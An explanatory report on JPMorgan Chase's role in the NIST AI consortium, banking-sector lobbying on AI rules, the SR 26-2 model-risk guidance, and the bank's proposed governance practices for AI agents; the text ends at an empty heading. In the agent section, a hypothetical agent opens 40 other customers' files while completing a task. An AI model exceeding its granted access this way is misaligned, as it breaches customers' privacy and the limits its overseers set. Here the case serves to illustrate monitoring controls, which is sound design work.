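# JPMorgan Chase, the NIST AI Consortium and U.S. Policy on AI in Finance

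## JPMorgan Chase's membership of the NIST AI consortium

JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, belongs to the NIST AI Consortium. The consortium's companies, universities and non-profit organizations work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a U.S. Commerce Department agency, on ways to measure and test artificial intelligence. The bank was among the first members in February 2024, when the group was called the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC). It was still on the member list in October 2026, after NIST had changed the consortium's name and much of its purpose. The bank also takes part in U.S. AI policy by belonging to trade associations that answer government consultations, by publishing its own proposals, and through its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, who deals directly with officials and AI companies.

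### NIST, the AI Safety Institute and the bank regulators

NIST develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. Its best-known work on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023. Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, described the framework as a voluntary resource for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. No law requires private companies to follow it.

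The consortium grew out of an executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order gave NIST a short time to complete many tasks. NIST (2023) listed a resource on generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or other content) to accompany the framework, guidance on authenticating and watermarking such content, benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, and environments to test them in. On November 1, the administration announced a U.S. AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and the next day NIST called for members of a supporting consortium. The institute was to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), beginning with abilities that could threaten national security. The consortium was to supply expertise that NIST lacked.

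NIST does not regulate banks, but several other agencies do, and JPMorgan Chase answers to most of them. The Federal Reserve supervises the parent company. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury Department, charters and examines the national bank that the parent owns. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation insures the deposits and plans for the failure of large banks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has authority over products such as credit cards and mortgages, while the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversee the securities and derivatives businesses. Bank examiners also look at model risk management, the checks a bank applies to its quantitative models because a wrong or misused model can cause losses or harm customers. On April 17, 2026, SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 supervisory guidance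 on this subject. A NIST document does not have the standing of supervisory guidance with a bank unless a regulator or a contract adopts it.

Although NIST set up the consortium with the most advanced AI in mind, it wanted users as well as builders to join. At the launch, it described the consortium as a way to unite "AI creators and users" with academics, government researchers and civil society. JPMorgan Chase uses AI far more than it builds frontier models. The bank does not appear to have explained publicly why it joined, but its incentives suggest possible reasons. A bank that runs another company's model has to judge whether the model is good enough for the job, and may have to defend that judgment to an examiner. Common test methods would make both tasks easier, and a member has some chance of steering those methods towards problems that occur in finance.

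### How membership works

NIST opened applications on November 2, 2023, with a Federal Register notice titled *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). It asked each applicant for a letter of interest describing its intended role, the expertise it would bring, and the products, services, data or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST would choose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. It had received more than 600 letters by January 15, 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023).

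A successful applicant then signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST. The 2023 notice set out what NIST expected members to contribute:

- technical expertise in at least one of a long list of areas, from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and AI governance to explainability, fairness and economic analysis
- models, data or products that help demonstrate safe and trustworthy AI
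- infrastructure for consortium projects
- space and support for visiting researchers, workshops and conferences

Much of the first item is ordinary work for a large bank, which has to explain credit decisions, test for unfair treatment and monitor systems already in use. A member could therefore be useful without sharing a model or a dataset.

NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, dated July 2026, require each organization's CRADA to name every employee who contributes, even informally or briefly. Each member has a principal investigator and a project team, and new team members cannot take part until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming them. If JPMorgan Chase is an active member on these terms, NIST holds a document that names the bank's participants, though no copy appears to be public.

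### From the launch to the 2026 restart

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium on February 8, 2024, with more than 200 members. Reuters' *US says leading AI companies join safety consortium to address risks* named JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America alongside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. NIST also listed Citigroup, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank, Regions Bank and Wintrust, the card networks Mastercard and Visa, and the fund manager Vanguard. Two associations that represent banks also joined: the Bank Policy Institute (BPI), a research and advocacy group for large U.S. banks, and the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a global association of financial firms.

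The members divided their work among five groups, on risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red teaming, and safety and security. They first met in person in December 2024 at the University of Maryland, when the consortium had more than 290 members. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* lists three pieces of work that members presented there: a voluntary template for organizations to report how they manage the risks of generative AI, work on how to evaluate whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and an assessment of safeguards against deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as a service. The reporting template is closest to a bank's daily concerns. NIST did not say which members had worked on any of the three.

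Little public activity followed. In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, and with it the mandate the consortium was set up to serve. The next month, Fortune (2025) discussed the possible gutting of the institute, although the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing. The institute continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with different priorities. In 2024 its stated mission had been to advance the science of AI safety. By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the center's focus areas as the spread of AI through the U.S. economy, support for the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, and the secure deployment and protection of U.S. systems. The same presentation described a "re-envisioned" consortium as still to come.

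On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, following a recommendation in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and invited new members. The group's stated purpose also changed. In 2023 NIST had wanted metrics to promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". NIST (2026) kept most of that sentence in the new notice but shortened its ending to "the development and use of AI". It also added aims such as promoting AI technology developed in the United States.

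FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* called the announcement the first news of the consortium in some time, and said that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. This is slightly overstated, since the account of the 2024 meeting describes some results, but the complaint is fair because NIST had promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent".

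The program itself changed less than the language. NIST named six task groups:

- **Testing, evaluation, verification and validation.** This group prepares "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST will submit to the private bodies that write them. The subject is how to determine whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use.
- **Annotation for AI risks and validity.** Members help develop a tool kit for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for use in an existing NIST program.
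- **Evaluation and measurement methods.** The group looks for gaps and open questions in the science of evaluating AI.
- **Bias effects and generative AI limitations.** Together with IARPA, a research agency for the U.S. intelligence services, members study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack.
- **Documentation cards.** These are standard templates for describing datasets, models, whole AI systems and the tests that developers have run on them.
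- **Chemical and biological security.** NIST is restarting this group from the earlier consortium.

The testing and documentation groups look most relevant to a bank. A bank that buys a model needs to know what the developer tested, and a standard card would give it the same kinds of information from every supplier. The work on leaks and attacks also matters to a company that holds customers' financial data, though NIST says the goal of that work is to use language models for intelligence analysis.

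NIST expected the consortium's activity to "resume in earnest" in August 2026. It is hard to tell whether it did. NIST updated the member list on October 20, so it is still maintaining the consortium, but there appears to be no public account of a task group meeting or producing a document since August.

Meanwhile, the former safety institute has had further upheaval. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some had not done so. By November the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The same Associated Press story, in ABC News' *Staff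 at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), said that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The consortium's members therefore cannot count on a steady partner, though none of this proves that the consortium has stalled.

### Which financial members remain

JPMorgan Chase is on the member list that NIST updated on October 20, 2026, which has about 190 entries, including a few duplicates. Three of the seven banks on the first list remain.

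| Type of organization | On both lists | On the February 2024 list only |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Regions Bank | Bank of America, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank, Wintrust |
| Card networks and fund managers | Mastercard, Vanguard | Visa |
| Trade and sector bodies | BPI, IIF, Cyber Risk Institute, EDM Council, Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center | None |

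The firms in the right-hand column may not have chosen to leave. NIST gives no reason for any absence, and no explanation from Bank of America or Wells Fargo has been found. The consortium has also shrunk, and the absences are not limited to banks. NIST still cited more than 290 member organizations in March 2026, and the names missing in October include Accenture, Databricks, Hugging Face and Stanford's AI institutes.

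Between those dates, NIST told existing members that they must sign an amendment accepting the new terms, although they did not have to reapply after the renaming. It sent drafts only to original members whose agreements were still active. A bank could be missing because it declined to sign, its lawyers had not finished, or its earlier agreement had lapsed, or for an unrelated reason. There is less uncertainty about the firms that stayed, but NIST does not say that everyone on the October list has signed. The bank's name there is good evidence of continuing membership but no evidence of how active it is.

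### What the bank has contributed

There is no public account of what JPMorgan Chase has done in the consortium. The bank appears in the member lists and in press reports of the launch, including one in the ABA Banking Journal, a trade publication for bankers. No task group roster, workshop program or other consortium document that names it has come to light. Its letter of interest would at least show what it offered in 2023 or early 2024. NIST warned applicants that it would not treat the contents of these letters as proprietary, but the bank's letter does not seem to be available either.

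Since the consortium was renamed, a member's silence has been very little evidence of inactivity, because the amended CRADA restricts members to a set text when they speak publicly about the consortium. Members may say that they are collaborating with NIST to establish a new measurement science for AI, and must add that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products. NIST also instructs them: "Any further public statements should not be made." A bank that had spent the autumn of 2026 drafting a testing standard could therefore not simply say so. Members may repost NIST's announcements, but must send opinion articles to the agency for clearance before publication.

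JPMorgan Chase's silence during the first two years is slightly more informative, because other members were speaking publicly about their involvement then. The IIF issued a statement about joining on the day of the launch (IIF, 2024). Electronic Payments International ran a separate story on Mastercard's entry, and LF AI & Data, an arm of the Linux Foundation, announced that people from its generative AI community had joined all five working groups. JPMorgan Chase seems to have published nothing comparable. Even so, a press release is a poor measure of work, since a company can announce its membership and then send nobody to the meetings, and a bank whose specialists attend every call may see no benefit in publicizing it.

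### The bank's AI policy staff

Terah Lyons, a managing director at JPMorgan Chase, is the bank's global head of AI policy. According to a biography MIT Technology Review published for one of its events, she joined in January 2024, a few weeks before NIST announced the consortium's members. She sits on the management teams of both the government relations department and the chief data and analytics office, which puts her in touch with the people who lobby on AI and those who run it. Lyons was the founding executive director of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies, academics and civil society together to develop voluntary standards and is itself a member of the consortium. Before that, she advised the U.S. chief technology officer on AI policy under President Barack Obama.

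Christine Graham works closer to the bank's supervisors. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group that also belongs to the consortium, listed her among its event speakers as the bank's director of global regulatory affairs for AI and data. She aligns the bank's advocacy on AI and data regulation with its business, risk and policy work. She came from the Federal Reserve Board, where she built teams in large bank supervision, led the policy function for operational resilience (a bank's ability to keep running through a disruption) and advised Michael Barr when he was vice chair for supervision. Neither her biography nor Lyons's mentions the consortium, so it is unclear whether either of them belongs to the bank's project team there.

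## How trade associations carry banks' views to the Treasury and regulators

Before changing a policy, U.S. agencies often publish a request for information (RFI), which invites written comments by a deadline, and they usually post the comments online. A bank can submit its own comments, rely on a trade association, or do both. BPI, which also belongs to the NIST consortium, has commented on behalf of large banks in at least three consultations that dealt with AI, writing to the bank regulators in 2021, the Treasury Department in 2024 and the White House science office in 2025. Its letters are good evidence of what the industry wanted but much weaker evidence of JPMorgan Chase's own position.

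### From a bank to an association's letter

Trade associations commonly gather comments from specialists at member banks, circulate a draft letter and send a version that most members can accept. The finished letter doesn't show whether one bank wrote a whole passage or whether another objected to it and was overruled.

The members also have different interests. In its letter to the regulators, the Bank Policy Institute (2021) described its members as universal banks, regional banks and major foreign banks, which together made nearly half of the country's small business loans. A bank that builds many of its own AI systems may worry most about how examiners will judge them, while a smaller one may care more about getting information from its suppliers. Letters written for all the members tend to focus on the points they share.

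These letters describe BPI's members by type but do not name them. JPMorgan Chase fits the description of a universal bank, but the letters do not show whether it is a member or has a seat on BPI's board. Both can be checked against BPI's own lists of members and directors. Even if the bank had a board seat, a BPI letter would not be a statement by JPMorgan Chase unless the bank endorsed it.

### The Treasury's 2024 consultation

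On June 12, 2024, the Treasury asked for comments on AI across finance, including insurers, fund managers and financial technology companies as well as banks. The 19 questions in the U.S. Treasury's *Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* covered the kinds of AI that firms used, how they tested it and guarded against discrimination, how they managed outside suppliers, and what new laws or guidance might help. The Treasury noted that the regulators' principles on model risk did not depend on any particular technology, but "may not be applicable to certain AI models and tools". Some firms had already told the Treasury that their risk frameworks might not be adequate for newer AI.

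The Bank Policy Institute (BPI) replied on August 12, the closing date, with *Comments on the Uses, Opportunities and Risks of AI in Financial Services* (2024). It asked the government to look at the risk of each activity and treat AI like any other way of carrying it out, so that a model would not face heavier requirements merely because it was labeled AI. Under this approach, a tool that sorts internal emails would get light checks and a model that sets credit limits would get strict ones, whether or not either used AI. BPI also warned that rules written for all AI would be "counterproductive" because banks use AI for so many purposes and the technology changes so quickly.

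BPI had been making this argument for years. In 2021 it asked five federal agencies, in almost the same words, not to burden AI models because of how people characterized them. It went further then, arguing that AI posed no unique risks that banks could not manage under existing rules, and that new regulations were unnecessary. It assured the agencies there were "very few instances" in which AI would make decisions entirely by itself. That was a reasonable description of banking in 2021, but it is now outdated because of the arrival of AI agents, software in which AI chooses which tools, systems or information to use to pursue a goal.

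The Treasury received 103 letters. Jensen and Laxton (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, summarized them that December. They found broad support for existing laws and guidance, but concluded that these might need strengthening as AI develops. The Treasury recommended five next steps:

- continued cooperation on standards, at home and abroad
- more study of gaps in regulation and of possible harm to consumers
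- clearer statements from regulators about how their existing frameworks apply to AI
- more sharing of information between firms and agencies
- a check by each firm that its uses of AI comply with existing law before it deploys them

None of these was a new rule for banks, and the result mostly suited BPI. The Treasury proposed no separate rules for AI and agreed that many existing laws apply whatever technology a firm uses. However, it left open whether the privacy and credit laws protect consumers well enough, and the administration that had asked the questions had only about a month left in office.

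JPMorgan Chase appears once in the report, in a footnote about an enforcement action that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over the bank's handling of checking account screening information. The bank may still have commented, because Jensen and Laxton leave most respondents unnamed and also drew on comments made directly to Treasury staff. No letter from the bank has been found, but one would be in the public docket, TREAS-DO-2024-0011.

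Associations supply evidence as well as opinions. The report includes a finding from the IIF, another association in the consortium, which surveyed 65 financial firms. Of these, 86% expected generative AI to moderately or significantly increase the number of models they keep.

### A finance version of the NIST framework

Respondents also asked how NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework related to what bank supervisors expect, including whether following it would satisfy an examiner. Respondents supported a version written for finance, and Jensen and Laxton suggested that regulators update their guidance to explain where the framework fits.

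The industry got its own version in February 2026, when a Treasury-backed oversight group released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. It has 230 control objectives, which are statements of what a firm's safeguards should achieve. More than 100 institutions contributed to the framework, but nothing found so far establishes that JPMorgan Chase was one of them. Even if it was, being one of so many contributors would reveal little about the bank's influence on the text.

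### What consumer groups objected to

Consumer Reports, a product-testing and consumer advocacy group, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also wrote to the Treasury. Jensen and Laxton rarely say which groups made the consumer-side arguments, so these two organizations may not hold every view that follows.

One set of objections concerned personal data. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute incorrect information that a lender used in certain credit decisions. A respondent pointed out that the law does not cover all consumer data or everyone who supplies it, so errors in newer kinds of data could be hard to challenge. Others said that financial privacy law often lets firms share a customer's information unless the customer opts out, and they wanted firms to ask for permission first.

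Another respondent wrote that imprecise AI models that look for suspicious activity had led banks to close accounts improperly, and that customers had no appeals process and no right to the prompt return of frozen money. The respondent added that because banks did not have to explain these decisions, it was hard to tell whether a discriminatory tool had played a part. In the footnote to this passage that names JPMorgan Chase, Jensen and Laxton cite the enforcement action as an example of how credit reporting law can sometimes require a notice after a decision about a deposit account.

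Some respondents suggested remedies that went well beyond anything BPI would accept. These included requiring firms to test chatbots before launch, or even to get a regulator's approval before using an AI system with customers.

BPI replied that existing law already covers these risks. It told the Treasury that the requirements on fair lending, consumer protection, privacy and model risk apply to everything a bank does, with or without AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, though not an ally of the banks at the time, agreed that consumer laws apply regardless of the technology used. The disagreement is over whether customers can use these laws. Even if banks are right that the law forbids a model to discriminate, critics may be right that a rejected applicant will never find out that it did.

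The two sides were closer on nonbank lenders. BPI had complained in 2021 that these companies, though bound by fair lending law, do not face regular examinations or model risk guidance, and several of the Treasury's respondents also wanted more even enforcement. The point was a good one, though BPI had an obvious commercial interest in making it.

BPI's 2024 reply relied partly on model risk management requirements. In 2026 the regulators left generative AI out of their guidance on that subject, so the guidance no longer supports BPI's reply.

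### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the guidance known as SR 11-7 in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. It called for careful development and use of models, effective validation, and governance with clear policies and controls. BPI said that, in practice, developers explained why each input belonged in a model, and validators decided whether the model's workings were clear enough for its intended use. BPI added that if the risk was high, the bank could monitor the model more often, add human review or reject it.

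These checks suit models that make predictions. If a model estimates that 3% of a group of borrowers will default, the bank can later count the defaults. A language model that drafts replies to customers is harder to check this way, because many replies could be acceptable and the same request may produce a different one next time. The bank may also know little about how the model works. Firms told the Treasury that suppliers did not always give them the information they needed to assess the risks, and that the enormous number of parameters in generative models made it harder to explain any particular result.

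In 2021 BPI called the guidance "flexible enough" to cover AI, but wanted regulators to state more clearly that banks could adapt it to the risk. By October 2025, when it wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, BPI was arguing that the guidance fitted modern AI badly. The spread of generative AI through business in the meantime helps explain the change.

The replacement, SR 26-2, followed in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps much of the old approach but ties the amount of checking to a model's complexity, its purpose and how much business depends on it. The three agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, including JPMorgan Chase. They also state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance, although examiners can still act on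 breaches of law or unsafe practices caused by poor management of model risk.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's general risk management should guide its choice of controls for these systems.

### Three systems under the new guidance

Suppose a large bank's lending business uses one AI system to score credit applicants, another to summarize loan files for staff, and an AI agent to handle borrowers' complaints.

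| System | Does SR 26-2 cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A statistical model that estimates each applicant's chance of default | Yes | It turns data into a quantitative estimate and is neither generative nor agentic |
| A language model that summarizes loan files | No | It is generative AI |
| An agent that reads a complaint, looks up the account and issues a refund | No | It is agentic AI |

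The bank would treat the credit-scoring model as important because it affects many loans. It would check the reasoning behind the design, compare predicted defaults with actual ones, and watch for signs that the model was failing as the economy changed. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, along with the 2011 guidance.

The summarizer could do real damage by omitting a large debt, but the bank has to devise its own checks for that. Even without the footnote, the guidance might not have applied to this system, because the agencies define a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, and a summary is text.

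If the agent makes a mistake, money moves before anyone has read the output. If the agent also consults the credit-scoring model, the guidance would presumably still cover the model but not the agent that acts on its score, so the bank would be using a well-tested score in a decision process with no equivalent guidance.

### How much of the change came from lobbying

BPI's October 2025 letter cannot have started the revision. The OCC had already issued a bulletin telling community banks that they did not have to validate their models every year. *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the agency described the bulletin as the first step in a broader review for banks of all sizes. The OCC's news release on these measures is dated October 6, about three weeks before BPI wrote to the White House. OCC (2026) presented the April guidance as the next step it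 had planned at that time.

The case that earlier lobbying had an influence is stronger. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that the new guidance reflects industry feedback over the previous fifteen years, as well as their own supervisory experience. BPI had asked for flexibility and for checks proportionate to risk, and the agencies provided both. But the administration also wanted to reduce the burden of regulation, and the Treasury had publicly questioned in 2024 whether the old principles suited all AI. Any of these could have been enough to prompt a revision.

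The exclusion of generative AI is harder to attribute to the banks. BPI had argued that regulators should focus on an activity's risk, regardless of how the technology is labeled. The footnote does sort systems by label, but it removes guidance, whereas BPI had feared that labels would add a burden. The exclusion also did not clearly benefit banks. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the revision leaves bankers to resolve many concerns about AI, especially AI agents, on their own.

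Industry pressure probably helped loosen the guidance for ordinary models. There is much less evidence that it produced the gap for generative AI, and no evidence found so far links JPMorgan Chase to either change.

### What has filled the gap

In April the OCC announced that the agencies would follow the footnote with a request for information (RFI) "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. No report of its publication has turned up, and no response from BPI or JPMorgan Chase is known. BPI and the American Bankers Association, another trade group, wrote a joint letter on the security of AI agents, but it is separate from the RFI. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) thought that by June the regulators had signaled that AI was moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical.

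*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners had already begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who described a growing effort by regulators to contain the risks of AI.

On November 4, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners to use when they review AI in banks. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance did not cover. Its sixteen components cover matters such as what an agent may do, who is accountable for it, and how the bank would recover from a failure. Examiners can also ask whether a person approves each action or only monitors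 the system and can step in.

The framework comes closer than SR 26-2 to what BPI requested in 2024. Under it, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and they should focus more on the consequences of a failure than on how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. By that reasoning, the complaints agent would need much tighter controls than the summarizer. OCC examiners can raise these questions at JPMorgan Chase's national bank, but they cannot enforce the framework as a rule because it creates no new expectations or binding standards for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

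Some officials want firmer oversight. State attorneys general have urged Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, which, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, had spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. SR 26-2 has a similar effect, because an examiner who finds that a bank has ignored it must show a breach of law or an unsafe practice before acting.

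## What JPMorgan Chase itself proposes for governing AI agents

Terah Lyons, who leads JPMorgan Chase's work on AI policy, described the bank's general position in a late 2025 interview for the newsletter of the Financial Services Forum, a trade association to which the bank belongs. She said the bank wanted "clear guardrails" for the responsible use of AI, recognized that existing rules apply, and hoped to avoid a fragmented framework that could hinder innovation. For high-risk uses such as credit decisions, she said, the bank relied on its own highly constrained models, in which every action was "transparent and traceable".

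This is close to what BPI had been telling the government, and it leaves most of the hard questions open, including who should set the guardrails and which rules were at risk of fragmenting. Lyons's answer on credit was more concrete but is hard to apply to AI agents. A bank can tightly constrain a credit model because the model does one job, but an agent is useful largely because it chooses its own steps. JPMorgan Chase took up that problem the following summer.

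### The letter to the Financial Stability Board

JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, a letter dated July 22, 2026, answered a request for comments issued by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that makes non-binding recommendations. The FSB's draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), offered financial firms a "menu" of 12 practices. Four covered the governance of a whole organization, and eight covered particular uses of AI, from the first risk assessment to the management of outside suppliers. The FSB said it did not intend to set an international standard.

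The letter still matters for U.S. policy, mainly because the bank addressed it to Michelle Bowman, who chairs the FSB committee responsible for the work and is the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. The Federal Reserve had left AI agents out of SR 26-2 in April. Two weeks before the letter, *Bowman: Low-risk AI usage should get lighter regulatory touch* (Campbell, 2026) reported that she was working with regulators abroad to emphasize innovation in banking, including with AI. The United States also held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies at the time, and an official statement in Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* described the planned final report as "a US G20 deliverable".

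FSB (2026) lists more than 120 respondents, including BPI, the American Bankers Association and the IIF. Of the largest U.S. banks, only JPMorgan Chase is on the list, though others could have asked the FSB not to publish their replies. In a footnote, the bank says that it supports "many of the comments" from trade associations and other industry groups, but it does not say which ones.

The bank left the FSB's seven specific questions blank and put its whole reply under an open invitation for other comments. It supplied no case study, although the FSB had asked for more of them, and no figures on its own agents. It described a framework that it was "building today" for more advanced future agents, so the letter is better evidence of what the bank thinks sensible than of what it has in place. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*,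 the bank's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, had spoken of deploying agents during 2026 that could run on their own for hours. He added that security concerns meant longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use.

### What counts as an agent

The bank defines an AI agent as software in which the AI chooses its own tools, systems or information, without explicit human instruction, to accomplish a broader goal. The FSB describes agentic AI more narrowly, as systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently. Under the bank's definition, a program that only chooses which documents to read could be an agent. The definition includes some fairly harmless software, which helps explain why the bank insists that agents should not all face the same controls.

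It illustrates the point with two agents. One has read-only access, summarizes internal research reports, and routes them to the relevant analysts. The other deals with customers, takes in unvetted messages, sees personal information, and can take actions or communicate externally.

### The eight practices

JPMorgan Chase does not specify which controls each of the two agents would need, but an example makes its eight practices easier to follow. Suppose a customer emails the customer-facing agent to say that she has moved and wants a replacement card sent to her new address.

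The list begins with attribution and traceability. A firm should be able to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and ordinary software, and to find out who started, approved or supervised the agent. Depending on the use, it may also need to record the information the agent retrieved and the tools it used. For the research summarizer, a log of the reports it opened and the analysts who received them may be enough. If the replacement card goes to a stranger, the bank will want to reconstruct much more, including the email, the customer record the agent consulted and the authorization for the change. JPMorgan Chase advises against treating agents as "synthetic employees", even though some of these controls resemble those for staff.

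Environmental constraints limit where an agent can operate and what it can connect to. The summarizer needs access to the research library and an internal messaging system, but probably not the internet. The customer-facing agent has to communicate with people outside the bank, so the bank cannot isolate it in the same way, but it could block the agent's access to trading systems.

Within those limits, the bank recommends least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access a task requires. It argues that a login is too crude a control for software that selects its own actions, so permissions should also depend on the circumstances and on whose authority the agent is using. The summarizer might work with the permissions of the analyst it serves, so it never shows her a report she could not open herself. The customer-facing agent might have its own identity, with permission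 to read an address and propose a change to it, but not to make the change.

Permissions set in advance may not be enough, because an agent's behavior can depend on what it encounters while working. The bank therefore suggests checking an action just before it takes effect. This approach draws on "zero trust", a security principle that nothing should be trusted merely because it is already inside the system. The customer's email could be fraudulent, so a separate control would compare the address change with the agent's purpose and authority, regardless of what the agent had concluded. For the summarizer, a block on sending anything outside the bank might be enough. The bank also wants common standards for establishing which agent is acting, and with what authorization, when agents deal with each other. NIST would be an obvious place to develop these standards, though the bank mentions neither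 NIST nor the consortium.

Escalation boundaries define when an agent must stop, ask for confirmation or hand over to a person. They depend on how serious, sensitive and reversible an action is, and on whether it affects anyone outside the firm. A firm might prohibit some actions and require one or two human approvals for others. The summarizer may need no approval, because an analyst can ignore a bad summary. Sending a card to the wrong address is harder to undo, so an employee might have to confirm the address first. The bank cautions that human review has practical limits, especially when several agents work together, and recommends automatic safeguards alongside it.

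The sixth practice is evaluation before and during use. Testers should evaluate the whole process, including the underlying model, its tools, its memory and its links to other systems. For the summarizer, this would mostly mean comparing summaries with the original reports. For the customer-facing agent, testers would also try to get it to exceed its authority. After launch, the bank would monitor intermediate steps as well as results. Checking only the results would miss, for example, an agent that sends the right card to the right address but opens 40 other customers' files in the process.

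A firm also needs ways to halt, restrict or override an agent, and a plan for when something the agent relies on breaks down. Analysts would work more slowly without the summarizer, but switching off the other agent halfway through a request could leave the customer with a canceled card and no replacement, so the firm would need a safe state to return to or staff ready to take over. JPMorgan Chase adds that firms should consider what would happen if a system update changed the behavior of a model an agent depends on.

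The last practice is human accountability. Identifiable people should be responsible for each system, its approved uses and its important actions. The bank distinguishes accountability from oversight, which can be partly automated. A manager could be responsible for the summarizer and have someone check a few summaries each month, while the customer-facing agent would need something closer to continuous oversight. Firms should also study how often reviewers approve, change or override an agent's work. An employee who approves every address change within two seconds is probably not checking them.

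Few of these ideas are new to a bank's security staff, and JPMorgan Chase presents them as extensions of its existing risk management. The biggest change is timing. A bank can usually approve a conventional model before launch and then review its outputs, but some important decisions about controlling an agent have to happen while it is running.

### Flexibility for banks and minimum controls for suppliers

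JPMorgan Chase wants regulators to let each firm match its controls to the agent's independence, its possible effect on customers or markets, and how easily someone could reverse its actions. It prefers guidance that offers example practices over fixed technical requirements, because many methods for governing agents are immature and companies do not yet apply them uniformly. A detailed rule written in 2026 could easily force banks to keep using a method after a better one appears.

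The bank is firmer about the companies that sell it AI, suggesting "policy expectations" that they maintain baseline minimum controls and give customers adequate information. It cites a 2023 FSB toolkit that lists direct requirements or expectations for critical service providers as one way to manage systemic risk.

A supplier could fairly object that its technology is changing just as quickly, and that it often does not know how a bank will use its product. Minimum controls strict enough for the customer-facing agent would be excessive for the summarizer, which is nearly the same argument the bank makes against uniform controls.

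The best argument for the bank's position is that banks need information from their AI suppliers. A bank cannot judge the risk of an agent if the supplier will not explain how it tested the system, what changed in the latest update or which other services the system relies on. Firms had already complained to the Treasury about such gaps. JPMorgan Chase may have enough bargaining power to insist on answers, but a community bank probably does not, and common expectations would spare thousands of banks from negotiating the same terms separately. Giving large banks more discretion is also easier to defend because examiners visit them regularly and can question their choices, while an AI company may have no financial supervisor at all.

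This argument strongly supports disclosure, since a supplier can describe its testing without knowing what each customer plans to do with the agent. It also supports a few basic controls that a customer may be unable to add later, such as a record of the agent's actions and a way to shut it down. The argument weakens as the list of controls grows longer and more technical, because the bank is then asking regulators to impose on suppliers the kind of rule it does not want for itself.

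The proposal could also treat two identical agents differently. The supplier of an agent the bank bought would have to meet the minimum requirements, but if the bank built the same agent itself, its own risk assessment would determine the controls. The bank does not discuss this case, though it already runs proprietary models for its most sensitive decisions. Regulators could fix the inconsistency by applying the same few minimum requirements to both agents.

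### What an examiner could enforce

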